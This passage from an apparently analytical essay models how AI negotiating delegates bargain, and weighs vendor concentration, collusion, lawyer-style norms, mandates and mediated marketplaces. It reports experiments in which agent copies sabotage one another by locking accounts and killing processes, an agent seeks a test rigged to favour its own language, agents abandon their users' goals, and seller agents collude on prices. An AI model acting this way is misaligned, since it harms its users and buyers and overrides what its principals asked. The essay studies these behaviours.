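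Recognition can also fail in several places at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a counterpart correctly identifies the product, an 80% chance that an update hasn't changed how it bargains, and an 80% chance that the user's instructions haven't either. If these are independent, the counterpart's information is reliable only 51% of the time, below the 5/9 (about 56%) needed to sustain softness. With 85% at each step, the information would be reliable 61% of the time, which is enough only if later meetings have a weight of at least 90%.

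A vendor can escape a bad record by selling the same model as a new product, whereas a lawyer who hides documents can't easily return under another name. A well-known vendor that rebrands also gives up customers' trust in the old name, so it has some reason to keep its record clean. A new company has less to lose. If counterparts respond by distrusting every unfamiliar delegate, honest new vendors are harmed too, and established ones gain an advantage unrelated to how well their delegates bargain.

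Companies' delegates have reputations too, but an individual customer deals with them too rarely to learn much. Vendors of consumer delegates could pool what their users' delegates see and warn a customer that a provider's first offer is never its best. The customer's delegate could then hold out against that provider and bargain less hard with others. It could also find a rival's offer before the call starts. In Compte and Jehiel's model, that kind of alternative leaves the provider with nothing to gain by acting stubborn.

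## When few vendors serve both sides, and when rules are shared

When a negotiation breaks down, a vendor that supplied both delegates has two disappointed customers instead of one. This gives the vendor a reason to make its delegates bargain less hard. Rules that all vendors follow might have the same effect without a dominant vendor. Either would count against the fourth premise, that nothing offsets the pressure toward toughness.

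### A vendor whose delegates meet each other

Suppose that a share k of a delegate's counterparts use the same vendor, and that each vendor picks one level of toughness to maximize its own customers' average gain. In the example market, a delegate of toughness t facing one of toughness u earns its principal (100 − t − u)(100 + 3t − u)/400 on average. When two of the vendor's own delegates meet, u equals t, and the formula becomes (10,000 − 4t²)/400, which falls as t rises. The vendor therefore maximizes

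k(10,000 − 4t²)/400 + (1 − k)(100 − t − u)(100 + 3t − u)/400.

The best t is where the derivative is zero, or −8kt + (1 − k)(200 − 6t − 2u) = 0. If all vendors are the same size, they settle at the same toughness, so u = t and

t = 25(1 − k).

| Vendors | k | Toughness | Deals that fail | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small ones | about 0 | 25 | 50% | 18.75 |
| Four equal ones | 25% | 18.75 | 37.5% | 21.5 |
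| Two equal ones | 50% | 12.5 | 25% | 23.4 |
| One | 100% | 0 | 0% | 25 |

The relevant measure is how often a vendor's delegates meet each other, which can differ greatly from the vendor's market share. If Meta supplied 90% of consumers' delegates but no company used one, k would be zero in bill negotiations. It must be close to zero today, since customers' agents still often reach call-center staff. It could rise if the same vendors sell to both sides. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, to ChatGPT subscribers on both the Pro and Business Premium plans.

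Running the same model on both sides isn't enough to produce restraint. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon sabotaged one another, for example by locking accounts and killing each other's processes. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to each other all defected at the same time. The concentration result assumes that the vendor measures what its customers gain when they deal with each other and designs the product accordingly.

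### Users who switch products or override the default

The formula also assumes that market shares stay fixed. Suppose one vendor has 80% of users on both sides and another has 20%. By the same calculation, the large vendor chooses a toughness of 4 and the small one 24. The small vendor's customers mostly meet mild delegates and average 28.0 per meeting, compared with 23.0 for the large vendor's customers. People who notice this will leave the large vendor, which then has less reason to be mild.

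A vendor can also raise its product's toughness to attract users. With two equal vendors at toughness 12.5, everyone averages 23.4. If one vendor moves to 25, its customers' average falls to 22.1 and the rival's customers' average falls to 20.5. Anyone comparing the two products would choose the tougher one, even though its users are worse off than before. If vendors keep competing this way, toughness returns to 25.

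So market concentration restrains hard bargaining only if users rarely switch vendors because of bargaining results. This is more likely for general-purpose assistants such as Muse than for products that only negotiate.

Users can also keep a mild product and tell it to bargain hard. In the example market, this helps them only if counterparts can see the change. A vendor that serves both sides could therefore discourage overrides by hiding each customer's instructions from other customers' delegates. Some users would probably override the default anyway, because the deals that still closed would look better.

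### Going easy on a fellow customer

Delegates from the same vendor might instead recognize each other, bargain softly among themselves and use a toughness of 25 against everyone else. With two equal vendors, each customer would get 25 in the half of meetings that are with the same vendor's delegates and 18.75 in the other half, or 21.9 on average. A quarter of deals would fail, the same share as when both vendors use a toughness of 12.5 against everyone, but the lost deals would be bigger.

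This arrangement reverses the incentive to switch. A customer of a vendor with 80% of the market would average 23.75, compared with 20 for a customer of a vendor with 20%. Users would have a reason to join the larger vendor, and the market could end up with a single vendor.

An individual customer could still object, because a visibly tough delegate would have earned them 7.8 more per meeting against another customer's soft delegate, and the vendor gave up that money to protect the other customer. A law firm in this position would have a conflict of interest. The American Bar Association's model rules bar a lawyer from representing both sides of a lawsuit, and they allow other conflicts only under conditions that include each client's informed consent, confirmed in writing.

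Customers might reasonably consent in advance to having their delegates go easy on one another, since someone who buys about as often as they sell does better in a group where every member does this. The case for consent is weaker for a household that only negotiates with companies. A company may be worth far more to the vendor than a user who pays $20 a month, and the vendor could favor the company by splitting the surplus unevenly, without causing any negotiations to break down. Law professor Mark Bartholomew, whose proposals appear in National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*, wants protections against self-dealing by shopping agents for related reasons.

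In several Mythos 5 runs of Anthropic's programming experiment, the agents ended their conflict by agreeing to test which language performed best. The losers then handed over the project and gave up on what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust. This truce was better than endless sabotage, but two of the three users lost out because of a test they hadn't agreed to.

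### When restraint becomes collusion

Fewer deals fail if delegates on opposite sides go easy on each other, but buyers pay more if delegates for rival sellers do the same. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each was trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

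In another case, reported in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated business, without being told to.

More sellers may make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers running on a small reasoning model took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion, and four sellers took 542. Five sellers never reached it in ten runs of 1,000 rounds. But Anthropic's groups of up to eight agents colluded almost immediately when they could talk privately, so five sellers may not be enough to prevent collusion among stronger models.

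Having more vendors is a less certain remedy. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers running on different models didn't always collude less than sellers sharing one model. Breaking up a dominant vendor could therefore bring back hard bargaining between buyers and sellers without stopping collusion among sellers.

According to Clubic, France's competition authority said in July 2026 that several companies feared agents negotiating prices with each other would collude. The authority also called for open standards so that no dominant company could set the market's rules alone.

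### Norms borrowed from lawyers

In October 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, reported that the company had been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarizes that report, describes the aim as "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user, how it should judge other AI systems without becoming ever more suspicious of them, and, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider, how insistent it should be. Anthropic declined to comment, and it isn't clear what the norms would require.

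The rules for lawyers limit deception more than they limit toughness. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. But the official comment says statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would take $40,000 can therefore usually say the client won't take less than $50,000. Another comment says lawyers needn't press for every possible advantage, so they may be mild but don't have to be.

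A vendor could probably adopt a stricter honesty rule on its own. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, delegates that presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit earned almost nothing extra, so users would lose little if their delegate stopped doing this.

A vendor could also make its delegates consult their users before walking away. This would save some deals, and users would lose little as long as counterparts can't see how tough a delegate is. The loss becomes large if rival vendors sell delegates with visible, unbreakable limits. Against a delegate of toughness 25, a user who always gives way earns a quarter less than one whose delegate is equally tough.

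A vendor that alone adopted a norm of soft bargaining should expect customers to leave, because its users would lose just as much in a tough market. Visibly insisting on an even split would be safer, but only if the vendor could find out how large the surplus is.

### What a signed mandate would prove

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic has also looked at having users sign a document that sets out an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to a mandate under the French Civil Code, which since 1804 has barred representatives from exceeding their authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so that law doesn't straightforwardly apply.

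Whether such a document would encourage toughness depends on what it proves. If it certifies a price limit that nobody can change until tomorrow, it gives delegates the proof of commitment they mostly lack today, and toughness becomes more profitable. A single vendor could offer this kind of certificate and might well gain users, so the practice could spread without a shared rule.

Xie (2026) is more optimistic about verification in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*. In this model, a buyer and a seller each give their agent a rule that software enforces. When neither can check the other's conduct, both choose rigid rules. Verification can let both relax them, but only if it covers the point in dispute.

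Suppose both principals want the buyer to keep 30% of an item's value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and asks for $70. The buyer's agent estimates it at $90 and refuses to pay more than $63. They don't reach a deal, even though they apply the same fairness rule. Proof that the seller's agent followed the rule wouldn't settle this, because the agents disagree about what the item is worth. A shared benchmark for the item's value might help.

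Xie also finds that sellers will often provide too little verification, because they ignore what buyers save on checking and the benefits to the wider relationship. They may provide too much when verification helps them charge more. A shared standard could therefore be useful even though vendors can issue their own certificates.

### Licenses and labels

Project Swap's researchers compare AI delegates with licensed professionals, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

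A single vendor could introduce the test of understanding without losing users, because they would benefit directly from a delegate that knew what they wanted. A duty to seek the best price is harder to apply to AI delegates than to stockbrokers. A stockbroker can look for the best offer among many traders, but when two parties haggle alone, the best price depends on how far the other side will give way. A strict duty to obtain that price might therefore require the delegate to bargain hard.

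Companies sometimes accept a professional duty voluntarily. Coinbase registered one of its products, Coinbase Advisor, as a fiduciary, which means it must act in its clients' interest. But its terms still make customers fully responsible for their trades, according to Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money*. The article reports that all five trading platforms in a review placed the risk of investment decisions on the customer. If vendors of negotiating agents do the same, certification may change their products less than it would if the vendors had to pay for failures.

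Bartholomew also proposes independent audits and "algorithmic nutrition labels". A label could show a delegate's average gain across all negotiations, including failed ones, which would expose very tough products that look good only on closed deals. A vendor with a moderately tough product would gain by publishing these figures first, if buyers trusted them. But the label would also show that moderate toughness beats softness, so the label wouldn't bring toughness below 25 in the example market.

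### Mediators and protocols

A marketplace can impose rules on both sides at once, which a vendor usually can't. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of an agent as a game and ask how a mediator could improve the result. In one of their examples, two parties about to bargain over a contract each choose a cheap or an expensive model, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves efficiency but shifts bargaining power toward that party. Both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90.

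If the platform bans the tool, the first party gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. Their combined gain rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off and would prefer a platform without the ban. Keeping both parties on the platform might therefore require a payment from the first party, which gains enough to compensate the second.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider payments that change which agents people choose. Suppose a marketplace in the example market charged 8 per meeting for using a delegate of toughness 25. The fee is slightly more than such a delegate can add to its principal's gain, so everyone would choose a soft delegate and nobody would pay the fee. Users would gain 25 on average instead of 18.75, and the rule might attract people to the marketplace, but the marketplace would need a reliable way to detect toughness. Merely recommending soft delegates wouldn't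 work, because each principal would gain by ignoring the advice.

Another possibility is to remove haggling. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which agents can research a purchase but can't set the price. A program takes the buyer's private maximum, capped at the catalog price, and the seller's sealed minimum, and sets the price halfway between them. For a trip with a catalog price of $1,050, a buyer's maximum of $1,000 and a seller's minimum of $910, the price is $955.

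The program prevents posturing and delay, but it can't verify that the figures are true. A buyer who would pay up to $1,000 can enter $930 and get the trip for $920. If the buyer enters $900 instead, there is no deal, and the two sides lose a surplus of $90.

Overstating what you need by 25 has the same effect under this program as toughness of 25 in the example market. The overstatement works even when the other side can't see it, because the program responds only to the figures it receives. If both sides distort their figures by the fixed amount that earns them the most, each distorts by 25 and they lose half of all deals. A marketplace that replaced haggling with this program could therefore make hidden toughness more profitable.

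Better design can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides keep their values private and a worthwhile deal isn't certain to exist, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Aldridge's (2026) survey of trading rules, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes that new technology changes the cost of such impossibility results but doesn't remove them. Auctions, which *Virtual Agent Economies* considers as a way for agents to share resources fairly, can lower that cost when there are many traders, but they offer less help to a customer with only one internet provider.
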